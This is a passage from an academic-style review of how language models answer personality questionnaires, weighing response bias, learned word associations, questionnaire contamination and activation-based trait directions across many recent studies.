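Yet a typical model's agreeableness is 1.2 points above the midpoint, six times the size of a typical bias. A group of people with the same biases but a trait standard deviation of 0.6 would have a bias share of 10%. Models and people could therefore differ in bias share even if their biases were the same. Psychometricians call this problem restriction of range.

Meyer and colleagues' data count against this explanation for their panel as a whole. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint for all five traits. Assistant training should have pushed agreeableness well above that. But many of these models are small, and a model that gives the same answer to every item has a trait estimate of exactly 3, the midpoint.

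The objection is more plausible for the most capable models. The proprietary ones had a bias close to the human level on some traits, but their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively. Together, these results suggest that trait levels vary much less among these models than among people.

Other work suggests that such models share a profile. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires in Chinese and English to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most scored above the midpoint on openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The study does not separate trait from bias, but the keying of its Big Five questionnaire helps to distinguish them. Eight of the ten emotional stability items are reverse-keyed,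 compared with four of the ten agreeableness items, so a habit of agreeing would raise agreeableness scores and lower emotional stability scores. A habit of disagreeing would do the opposite, so neither habit could raise both.

The evidence is incomplete because the models gave no valid answer to 27% of the emotional stability items. Still, it fits Zierahn and colleagues' finding that Big Five scores hardly distinguish 244 models from one another.

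If the objection is right about capable models, Meyer and colleagues are still right that ranking models by their questionnaire scores is unsafe, because a difference between two models may well reflect bias. But their conclusion that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves" needs qualifying, because the variance shares cannot establish it. For a single model, the relevant comparison is between the size of its bias and the distance of its trait estimate from the midpoint. A stable bias is also a property of the model, although not a personality trait.

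A different design can keep shared tendencies in view. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how moral each word is. They split the variance in the ratings into four parts:

rating = overall mean + consensus about the word + the model's bias + the model's own view of the word + noise

Consensus among the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and model-specific ratings of particular words for 16.9%. An analysis of differences between models' questionnaire scores would miss the consensus. The 16.9% reflects differences between models that a general preference for high or low numbers cannot explain. These differences were coherent across scales, since a model's deviations from the consensus on 13 scales predicted its deviations on the remaining scale better than they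 predicted other models' deviations. But rating words is not the same as describing oneself, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

### Models newer than GPT-5.4

Meyer and colleagues collected the proprietary models' answers in April and May 2026, and the newest OpenAI models they tested were from the GPT-5.4 generation. The most capable models showed less bias, so bias may have fallen further in their successors.

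Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered as 100 Lithuanian employees, using descriptions of real people. The questionnaires covered work and organisational change, not the Big Five, but two of them had both forward and reverse items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers to both kinds of item without flipping any, which measures the same thing as b.

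The models agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations on average. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with GPT-5.5 at +0.69. So response bias remains in some newer models, although for most it is modest compared with the differences between people.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that forward and reverse answers correlated negatively in all 31 models where they checked this, as they do in people. This is probably because the employee descriptions introduced real variation in attitudes, which outweighed the bias. That result is expected under the restriction-of-range argument when the range is wider. But each model received all 68 items in a single prompt, so it could also have matched its later answers to its earlier ones.

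Other studies include even newer models but do not separate trait from bias. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave Russian versions of 11 questionnaires to models including GPT-5.5 and found that BFI-2 scores were very stable across repeated runs, but a fixed bias would be just as repeatable as a trait. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but the models answered questions about motives as personas. None of this work repeats Meyer and colleagues' calculation on newer models that answer without a persona, so we can't assume that the 81% to 90% applies to them.

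### Doubts about sycophancy and social desirability

Sühr and colleagues suggested that training that rewards a model for pleasing people may cause the response bias. Meyer and colleagues doubt this because a model that has learned to agree with everyone should have a positive bias, but their panel showed both positive and negative biases.

A larger test of yes-or-no questions also found no general habit of agreeing. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun tested models on 37,975 variations of survey-style questions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. However, the questions were about classifying legal texts, and a model may answer differently when questions are about the model itself.

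Social desirability also fails as an explanation because it would change trait estimates without producing bias. A model giving socially desirable answers would agree that it keeps its cool and disagree that it worries about things, which would give a low neuroticism estimate. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, likewise treat desirability as a change in trait scores. They give a model the same questionnaire under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to make a good impression, and measure how much its estimated traits change. Some of the 10% to 19% of variance that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may therefore be social desirability.

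Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, so random noise does not explain it either. The bias was more stable within a single questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks. Meyer and colleagues conclude that it may be a separate phenomenon rather than a by-product of assistant training.

That conclusion seems premature. Biases in both directions rule out a uniform push towards agreement, but different companies' training could push in different directions. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results, all six Claude models agreed less than the human average and all four GPT models agreed more. The cause could be the text each company trains on, its later training or something else its models share. Meyer and colleagues tested only models with assistant training, so their data cannot distinguish between these causes. Comparing each model with its base version would show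 how much of the bias the later training adds.

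## The view that the structure comes from language

Response bias cannot explain all the structure in models' answers, because some models clearly respond to the content of the items. On the language view, the meanings of the items are enough to produce this structure. "Is talkative" is close in meaning to "is outgoing, sociable", and anyone who reads that a character is talkative will expect the character to be outgoing too. A model trained on human text has learned a huge number of such associations, so it could reproduce the correlations between traits without having any traits.

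Psychologists had much the same argument about people in the 1970s and 1980s. If someone rates a friend as both talkative and outgoing, the ratings may agree because of what the friend is like or because the two words have similar meanings.

### The dispute over ratings of people

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade thought that the structure in personality ratings came mostly from the meanings of words. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, observers forget much of what people did and fill the gaps with whatever seems similar in meaning to the things they remember. Romer and Revelle (1984) set out the evidence for this hypothesis in *Personality Traits* before criticising it.

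Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies with three kinds of information about the same behaviours: how often observers recorded them together on the spot, how strongly later ratings from memory correlated, and how similar the behaviours were in meaning. The correlations among the ratings from memory closely matched the similarities in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.75. The on-the-spot records matched the similarities in meaning much less closely, at 0.26, and matched the ratings from memory about as weakly.

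The gap between daily records and later ratings could be large. In 1931 Theodore Newcomb published observations of 30 boys at a summer camp. Loud expressions of delight or disapproval had a correlation of −0.14 with how the boys spent the quiet hour in the daily records, but 0.88 in the later ratings.

Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways, but denied that these differences are organised into traits. They thought that observers supplied the organisation.

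Block, Weiss and Thorne replied in 1979 that the records could be at fault, since counting simple acts is a poor way to measure a complex attribute. Shweder and D'Andrade called this "true but beside the point" because they needed a simple record to compare with memory.

Romer and Revelle then showed how such a record could produce the whole effect. Observers usually ticked only the category that best fitted each act, so a boy who took over a conversation might count as dominant but not as extraverted, although both words fit. Suppose eight people each show a different one of eight behaviours, and the observer writes 1 for that behaviour and 0 for the rest. Any two behaviours then correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14, however close they are in meaning. In the trait model that Romer and Revelle used, the correlation between dominance and extraversion should be 0.71.

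They tested this on eight graduate students, who read 32 statements about eight imaginary people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose the one trait that best described each statement, and the other four rated every statement on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the eight people from memory. The table shows how closely the resulting patterns of trait correlations matched.

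| Patterns compared | One trait per statement | Ratings on all eight traits |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and immediate record | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Meaning and memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The students who could choose only one trait reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's result. For the other students, the influence of meaning was already present in the immediate record, and memory did not add to it. This is good evidence that the method of recording can create an apparent distortion. It is weaker evidence about how people perceive behaviour, because the students read sentences that already contained trait words instead of observing behaviour themselves.

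For *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987), researchers videotaped eight discussion groups of six people, and observers recorded 16 types of behaviour as they watched. Other judges estimated afterwards how often each type had occurred. Judges also said how likely they thought the behaviours were to go together, and these beliefs accurately matched the correlations in both the live records and the later estimates. However, the judges mistakenly neglected how common each behaviour was.

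Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, took a middle position. They proposed that similarity of meaning affects ratings made with trait adjectives but not ratings made with verbs for particular behaviours. If they are right, the adjective-based BFI is more vulnerable to this effect than the IPIP-NEO.

People's beliefs about which behaviours go together seem to be roughly correct, at least in discussion groups, which counts against the claim that trait structure is a fiction. But the narrower claim that shared meaning raises the correlations between ratings remains credible. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues extended it to surveys generally with their semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers reflect both the respondent's attitudes and how the questions are related in meaning.

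### Why shared meaning still needs differences between respondents

*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) opens with D'Andrade's warning that it is easy to "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language". It lists shared meaning as one of five sources of correlation, along with a common cause, a direct effect of one characteristic on another, the rater's liking for the person and the rater's response style.

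Their example of shared meaning is "punctual" and "reliable". Both judgements may depend on how many minutes late someone usually is. If the strength of that dependence is 0.8 for "punctual" and 0.7 for "reliable", their correlation is 0.56, just as in the common factor model, but only because both words describe the same habit. A common cause, by contrast, explains two separate facts. For example, a brain injury can cause both headaches and dizziness, and those words refer to different things.

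The example also shows a limit of the language view. If everyone were equally punctual, the correlation would be zero, however similar the words were. Shared meaning determines which answers vary together, but something else has to make them vary. In people this is usually a real difference between them, while in most language model studies that found a tidy structure it was a persona prompt.

The structure of word meanings also differs somewhat from the structure of ratings of people. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, compared seven data sets built on the same 57 pairs of opposite adjectives. Five contained ratings of real people and two contained judgements about the words alone. Matching factors had an average similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means identical, whether the comparison was between two sets of ratings,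 two sets of judgements about words or one of each.

However, the judgements about words tended to be simpler. Two judges saw connections between most of the traits, and their judgements gave essentially three broad factors, with emotional stability and intellect largely merged into the others. So a respondent who relied only on a loose sense of which words go together might produce fewer than five factors.

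### Personality structure in text

Language models allow researchers to study these relations in meaning without human judges. One way is to use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, with similar lists for texts that are similar in meaning. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

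similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Milano, Luongo and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic analysis of test items through large language model embeddings*, used embeddings of questionnaire items to predict the factor structure of personality tests. An embedding requires only an item's wording, so some of the structure psychologists find in people's answers can be predicted before anyone answers. This is probably the clearest support for the language view. It also means that a researcher who finds the expected factors in a model's answers has to show that they reflect more than the wording.

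Embeddings can also help predict individual people's answers. Abdurahman et al. (2023) combined embeddings with people's ratings of some personality items to predict their ratings of items that nobody had rated. The predictions were about as accurate as those of human judges who had a financial incentive. But the embeddings only extend a person's real answers to new items, so the method could not make individual predictions for someone who had answered none.

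*The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) looked for a single dimension running through the whole vocabulary of personality. It used language models to analyse how trait words relate to each other in three sets taken from classic lexical studies. The general factor ran from undesirable to desirable traits, and it correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in a well-known set of human data that Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg published in 1997.

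The result may also help explain why four of the Big Five merged in the study of 244 models. If desirable traits are already closely associated in text, training that makes a model's answers more agreeable might also make them more conscientious and less neurotic, though nobody has tested this.

It is less clear what the 0.86 implies about people. Leising and colleagues point out that raters who like someone tend to call that person joyful and not jealous, whatever the person is like. The general factor in the human data could partly reflect this bias, and people also often praise their friends and criticise their enemies in text. The human data and the text could then agree because they share the bias.

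### Five dimensions in the probabilities of adjectives

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, looked for the Big Five without a questionnaire. They gave models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families a personal story and asked for one adjective to describe its author. For each of 100 trait adjectives, they recorded the log probability of the model giving that answer.

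This produced a table X with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. Common adjectives get higher probabilities whatever the story, so the researchers subtracted the averages. They then used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to principal component analysis, to split the table into three parts:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

V contains the relation of each adjective to each dimension, and U contains the position of each story. The singular values in Σ, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on, give the size of each dimension, and the share of the variance in the first five is

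(σ₁² + … + σ₅²) / (sum of all σ²)

The share was 74.3%. Suh and colleagues checked which adjectives were most important in each of the five dimensions and matched the dimensions, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

How the stories were produced weakens this result considerably. GPT-4 wrote them from a prompt that assigned each author high or low levels of the Big Five, so the stories varied along five dimensions by design, and an accurate reader would find those five again. The experiment shows that the models can connect a story about an extravert with words such as "energetic", but not that five dimensions would emerge from stories by real people, who differ in many other ways.

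The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is more informative. Suh and colleagues also trained a simple regression to predict each author's assigned traits from the adjective probabilities. The regression was right 91% of the time with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 89% of the time with the instruction-tuned version. Its accuracy was slightly higher with the base version in all four pairs of models they tested.

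Serapio-García and colleagues had found almost no agreement between two Big Five questionnaires in base models. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a model learns how trait words relate to each other when it learns to predict text. Assistant training may mainly add the ability to apply that knowledge when answering a questionnaire.

### What models remember of the questionnaires

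A model could also have learned the questionnaires themselves. The BFI appears in many papers and websites, often with its scoring instructions. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how much 21 models had learned about the BFI and three other questionnaires, on values, morality and dark traits. The table gives the results for the BFI.

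| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing keyword of an item (share correct) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Match each item to its trait (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give the score for each answer option (average error in points) | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Choose the answer that produces a given score (average error in points) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

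The models were poor at reciting items word for word. Across the four questionnaires, correcting a model's attempt took, on average, almost twice as many single-character changes as there were characters in an item. Refusals account for some of that distance, because a paragraph about copyright needs far more changes than a wrong guess to become a short item like "is talkative". The Claude models had some of the worst scores for this reason, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fill in 77% of the BFI's missing keywords.

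Most of these tests do not require any memory of the questionnaire, though Han and colleagues treat them all as measures of contamination. The prompt for matching items to traits lists the five traits, and anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can match it with "is talkative". Working out which answer gives a high score takes only the same understanding and some care with reverse-keyed items. The near-perfect results therefore fit the language view as well as they fit memorisation.

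GPT-5's ability to fill in missing keywords is better evidence. The last word of "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is hard to guess from the rest of the sentence, so GPT-5 has very probably seen the items. A comparison with new, unpublished items would still help show how many keywords a model can guess without having seen them.

GPT-4o produced some of the tidiest results in the work of Serapio-García and colleagues, but it could supply only about a third of the keywords, so those results probably don't come mainly from memory of the exact items. It could, however, identify the trait every item measured and how to score it. For an extraversion item, it could therefore have identified the trait and chosen an answer that fit whether the persona was extraverted.

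Models do not seem to apply the scoring key consistently when they have no persona to match. A model that applied the key would not agree with opposite statements or merge traits that the key keeps separate, but studies of models without personas found both patterns. Han and colleagues show that models can use the key when a prompt asks for a particular score, but leave open whether models use it without such a prompt.

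Contamination is likely to matter more in newer models. GPT-5 recalled more than twice as many BFI keywords as GPT-4o, and larger models within a family were generally more accurate about the scoring. Results that depend on a famous questionnaire are therefore harder to interpret now than in 2023.

### From twenty answers to nine other scales

If similarity of meaning were the whole explanation, a model should do no better than a measure of similarity. *From Five Dimensions to Many* tests this by having models play 816 Chinese participants in an online study conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models saw only 20 Big Five answers from each person and had to predict the person's responses on nine scales covering stress, coping, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience and similar topics.

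Human correlations between scales accounted for 92% of the variation in the correlations that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted. The figure was 52% for the comparison method, which used a smaller language model to score how related the items were in meaning and turned these scores into predictions. The smaller model was designed to judge how relevant a document is to a search. The researchers also had to reverse the comparison method's predictions for reverse-keyed items by hand, because relatedness alone does not distinguish opposites such as "is talkative" and "is quiet", which are both about talking.

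The models also exaggerated. Gemini's correlations were on average 1.42 times as strong as the human ones, so a correlation of 0.30 in people would become about 0.43. The researchers attribute this to noise in human answers, which weakens correlations, and they call the models "idealized participants". The standard formula for the effect of noise is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

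The average alpha was 0.75 for the people and 0.87 for the models. If both scales in a pair improved from 0.75 to 0.87, their correlation would grow by a factor of 0.87 / 0.75, or 1.16. Removing all the noise would give a factor of 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. The actual factor among the predicted scales was 1.41, so noise probably explains less than half of the increase. Among the 309 people who had answered most attentively, the correlations were only 1.08 times those of the full sample.

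Part of the rest may come from how little information the model has about each person. Two people with the same neuroticism score can differ in stress because one has just lost a job. The model is given only the 20 answers, so its predictions leave out such differences and link stress to neuroticism more strongly than the two are linked in real people. The predictions can still be good, since the models that exaggerated such links most also predicted individuals' scores best.

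### Psychological inference or knowledge from text

*From Five Dimensions to Many* concludes that the models show "genuine psychological reasoning" and not just matching of similar meanings. The comparison with the search model supports the second part of this conclusion. The search model can detect that anxiety and worry are related, but it has no obvious way to estimate how strongly self-compassion goes with low stress in real people. A large language model may have been trained on psychology papers, advice columns and novels that describe that relationship. Outperforming the search model therefore rules out the view that the structure comes only from similarity of meaning, but the structure could still come from relationships between traits described in the training text.

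The researchers also examined the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. Other language models read this text and identified which of the 20 answers each prediction relied on. The researchers compared the result with the weights in a statistical model trained on the real data. At the level of the five traits, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the method based on similarity of meaning. At the level of individual items, the language models' agreement with the statistical model fell to 0.21.

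A correlation over only five traits can easily be high, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.79 is less impressive than it looks. But the models did do poorly on items. They identified neuroticism as important for anxiety but did not identify which neuroticism item matters most. One would expect this from a system that learned about personality from text, because people write about anxious or moody characters but hardly ever about how well a single questionnaire item predicts an outcome.

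The models also tended to write a short summary of the person, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". When the researchers removed the 20 answers and supplied only a summary, the correlations matched the human pattern almost as closely as before. The models can evidently go from numbers to trait words and from trait words to new answers. This is inference in the ordinary sense of reaching a conclusion about someone from limited evidence, and it also depends on the associations between words that the language view describes. A psychology student who made the same predictions from textbooks would be reasoning too, even though the knowledge came from text.

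### Whose traits the statistics describe

The discussion-group study gives a reason to think that models' output statistics contain information about people, although those who hold the language view sometimes call them "only output statistics". If people's beliefs about which behaviours go together are roughly accurate, and people write those beliefs down, a model trained on their writing will learn something true about human personality. *From Five Dimensions to Many* shows that this knowledge can be detailed enough to predict how real people's scores are related.

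It is useful to distinguish statistics about people from facts about the model. A model can learn that anxious people tend to be less resilient without being anxious or resilient itself. The language view is strong here because it explains why answers are more orderly when the models are given a persona. A persona describes a person to whom the model can apply the associations it has learned between trait words.

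A model can learn from language that talkative people are usually outgoing, but this does not determine whether it will describe itself as either. Something else must set how strongly it reports each trait, perhaps assistant training, the prompt, or the traces of authors' personalities that *AI Psychometrics* expects models to absorb. The last of these differs from the language view because it concerns writing habits that a model might adopt as its own, not just facts about how traits are related.

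A model could have learned the structure of human personality from descriptions of people and also have acquired a disposition of its own, and both would affect its questionnaire answers. Separating the two effects requires evidence other than the answers, such as measurements of the model's internals. Researchers who use such measurements still have to control for how similar the items are in meaning.

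## The view that models represent psychological constructs internally

If a model represents psychological constructs internally, something in its activations corresponds to a construct such as extraversion or loneliness, and the model uses it when it answers. Researchers with access to the activations, which are several thousand numbers per layer for every token, can test this by recording and changing them instead of relying only on the model's answers.

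In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) distinguish three grades of evidence for this view. The weakest is decoding, where a simple regression can predict a person's trait score from the model's activations. Geometry is stronger evidence, where the relations between the activation directions for different traits resemble the correlations between those traits in people. The strongest is intervention, where changing the activations along a trait's direction changes what the model does.

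Decoding is weak evidence because activations can contain information that the model never uses. If a prompt mentions that a character is 62, a researcher can probably recover the age from the activations even while the model answers a question about the weather.

### How researchers compute a trait direction

Most recent work adapts persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula. The researcher prompts the model to answer questions in a way that expresses the trait and in a way that does not, averages the activations over each set of responses, and subtracts:

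v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose activations had only two numbers. If they averaged (5, 2) for outgoing responses and (1, 3) for reserved ones, the direction for extraversion, v, would be the difference, (4, −1). A researcher can then measure how far any other activation lies along v. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a positive multiple of v to its activations while it runs, which should make it sound more outgoing if v represents extraversion.

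The subtraction removes what the two sets of responses have in common, such as the topic, and keeps everything that differs. If outgoing responses are also longer, the direction will partly represent length.

### Comparing two sets of relations

Researchers calculate the cosine between each pair of trait directions and compare it with the human correlation between the same two traits. The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Here is an invented example with three traits.

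| Pair of traits | Correlation in people | Cosine in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Openness and neuroticism | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers, and here it is 0.87. It would still be 0.87 if every cosine were 0.2 higher or half as large. A high value therefore means that the same pairs are relatively close or far apart in both columns, not that the relations are equally strong.

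Each trait appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the usual significance test does not apply. Researchers instead shuffle the trait labels on one side and check how often the shuffled version matches as well as the real one. Three traits have only six possible orders, and two of them give 0.87, so this example would be no evidence. Sixteen traits have about 21 trillion orders, so researchers typically sample 10,000 of them.

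### Sixteen subscales in fourteen models

Hsu and colleagues started with the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires, which covered empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. The questionnaires have 114 items and 16 subscales in total. The models were seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions.

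The researchers first ran a role-play test like the one in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire, asked it to answer the other six as that student, and repeated this with each questionnaire in turn. The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations and exaggerated it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, the slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.53, where 1 would mean no exaggeration.

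Noise in the students' answers may explain the exaggeration, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers corrected for noise at the level of whole questionnaires, slopes in the models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. When they corrected at the level of subscales, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92. They reasonably trust the subscale figures less, because the Big Five questionnaire has only two items per trait and its reliability estimates are poor.

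The directions come from prompts containing answers to all 114 items, with the answers for one subscale set to the top or bottom of the scale and the rest set at random. After each prompt, the model answered 20 open-ended questions, such as how the person spends a weekend. Each direction is the difference between the averages of 200 "high" and 200 "low" responses.

The directions in the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B had a Mantel correlation of 0.66 with the human correlations, compared with 0.42 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 7B, 0.37 for Llama 8B, and close to zero for smaller models. No base model exceeded 0.14, and the base version of Qwen 14B was at 0.13. The researchers picked the layer with the best match in each model, which somewhat inflates the results. At a layer about 60% of the way through, the correlation for the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B drops to 0.51.

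Base models may have the relevant knowledge despite their low figures. Suh and colleagues found that base models could connect stories with trait adjectives slightly better than tuned models could. A base model may instead fail to write in character after reading 114 questionnaire answers, in which case its "high" and "low" responses would hardly differ in the trait.

Hsu and colleagues describe setting all of a subscale's items to the same end of the scale, but they do not mention flipping the answers to reverse-keyed items. Each Big Five trait in their questionnaire has one forward and one reverse item. If they did not flip the reverse item's answer, their "highly extraverted" person agreed with opposite statements, and the resulting direction would partly represent a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Their code is public, so other researchers can check whether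 the answers were flipped.

### The control for similar wording

The language view predicts that trait directions will resemble each other when their items have similar meanings. To test this, Hsu and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity of the items' wording and statistically controlled for it. The Mantel correlation averaged over all 14 models fell only from 0.115 to 0.113.

That average is not very informative, because most of the models had almost no human-like geometry to begin with. But the correlation fell by less than 0.03 in every model, so it must have stayed above 0.63 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B. Similar wording is therefore not the main source of the match in that model, where the match is clearest.

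The control does not remove everything a model could learn from language, such as how strongly people's descriptions link loneliness to dissatisfaction with life. Hsu and colleagues say they have not ruled out such learned associations. Like the comparison with the search model in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, their result counts only against the narrow version of the language view, which is based on similar items.

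### A probe that inflates its own results

For the decoding test, the researchers recorded activations at the last token before the model answered an item. They then trained a probe, a regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the student's real answer from those activations. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, 78 of 96 predictions of subscale scores on other questionnaires were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29.

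Correlations between the probes' predicted scores exaggerated the human correlations more than those between the models' own answers did. Across nine models, the slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77 for the probes and from 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' answers. The models therefore seem to contain a strong psychological structure that does not fully show in the smaller models' answers.

Hsu and colleagues then tested the probe on artificial data from 272 simulated respondents whose traits correlated just as the students' did. They mixed the trait scores into thousands of random numbers and added noise. The correct slope was 1, but the probe gave about 1.05 with little noise and about 1.5 with a lot. This is probably because noise makes related traits hard to tell apart, so the regression uses the same signals to predict both and its predictions become too similar.

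The researchers estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it, which left values between −0.09 and +0.66. The adjusted values still correlated at 0.88 with the slopes for the models' answers. However, the size of the correction depended on the reliability of the trait directions, which is a different measurement from the probe, and the researchers call the adjusted values approximate.

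The artificial data do not address another weakness of the probe. Because it is trained on the students' real answers, it can learn how traits are related in humans even if the model does not represent those relations. For example, if less extraverted students tend to be lonelier, a regression trained on some of the students could predict loneliness in the others even if the activations contained only a copy of the extraversion answers in the prompt.

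The results fit this explanation. The correlations between the probe's predictions matched the human pattern at 0.73 even in the instruction-tuned Qwen 0.5B, a tiny model with almost no human-like geometry. Shuffling which activations belonged to which student lowered the slope in Llama 8B from 1.70 to 0.25, but the slope would also fall if the activations held only copied answers. A better comparison would be a regression that predicts the students' other answers directly from those in the prompt, because only what the activations add beyond that could come from the model.

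### Weak effects from steering

Across the 14 variants, models with more human-like geometry also tended to exaggerate the human correlations more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68. Among the base models, the correlation was only 0.17. The base version of Qwen 14B had almost no human-like geometry, yet its answers had a slope of 1.28, so a model can apparently produce the human pattern without the directions that this method finds.

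Hsu and colleagues also added each subscale's direction to the activations just before an answer and recorded the changes on all 16 subscales. If the directions work like human traits, increasing loneliness should, for example, lower answers about life satisfaction. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the pattern of changes had a Mantel correlation of 0.28 with the human pattern when the directions came from a regression on the students' scores. When the directions came from the high and low prompts, which had produced the human-like geometry, the correlation was 0.14 and could easily be due to chance.

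Some of the strongest steering effects appeared in the instruction-tuned Qwen 3B, whose geometry had a Mantel correlation of only 0.03. If the geometry caused the answers, one would expect strong steering effects in models with high Mantel correlations.

In an earlier conference abstract, Hsu and colleagues concluded that models "encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs". The November 2026 text is more cautious, and the data support the cautious version. It states that the results establish decoding and geometric alignment under the methods tested, but do not show that the directions mediate the answers, that is, carry the prompt's influence to the model's response.

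### 385 traits of fictional characters

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) found a closer match with a much larger set of traits. Their human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people gave about 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". These ratings describe people's impressions of the characters' personalities, whereas Hsu and colleagues used people's answers about themselves. Two traits are close in the quiz data if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

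Geng and colleagues extracted the matching directions from the instruction-tuned model Qwen 2.5 7B. For each end of a scale, they told the model it was a character known for that trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and asked what it would do in everyday scenarios. They kept only the responses that another language model judged to express the trait strongly. Subtracting the average activations for one end from those for the other gave usable directions for 385 traits.

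The Mantel correlation with the human data was 0.77, over 73,920 pairs of traits. Near-synonyms could inflate this figure, because any model that can identify synonyms will place them together. When the researchers grouped traits that correlated at 0.8 or more in the human data and removed all pairs within a group, the correlation was still 0.71. The traits that matched worst included scales that have little to do with personality, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi".

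The choice of characters may have raised the match. The prompts for each trait used the five characters people had rated highest on it and the five they had rated lowest. Only 877 characters filled the 3,850 places, so each appeared for more than four traits on average. If the same characters represent both "kind" and "forgiving", the two directions will be similar partly because they share characters that were chosen using the human ratings.

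A check using prompts without characters suggests that this is only part of the explanation. On 220 traits where both methods worked, prompts that named only the trait gave a Mantel correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.78 for prompts that also named a character. The lower figure is still substantial, and it is the safer estimate of what the model encodes about the traits themselves.

### Two axes instead of five

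A principal component analysis of the 385 directions found two dominant axes. The larger one explained 37% of the variance and concerned intellectual competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and vague–precise. The other explained 22% and concerned warmth, with scales such as cruel–kind and friendly–unfriendly. The next axis explained less than 10%. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pair of axes in people's impressions of personality.

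This result does not contradict the Big Five. Principal component analysis puts the broadest contrasts first, and narrower traits could be spread over the later axes. It took 21 axes to explain 90% of the variance in the directions, so warmth and competence leave out much of it. Geng and colleagues regard the Big Five and these two axes as descriptions at different levels.

Warmth and competence are the dimensions on which people judge others, and Geng and colleagues conclude that this structure is "latent in language". On that interpretation, the geometry is evidence for the language view. The study adds to the recovery of the Big Five from word probabilities by showing that the relations between traits are also present in the model's activations. It does not show that the model learned these relations from anything except descriptions of people.

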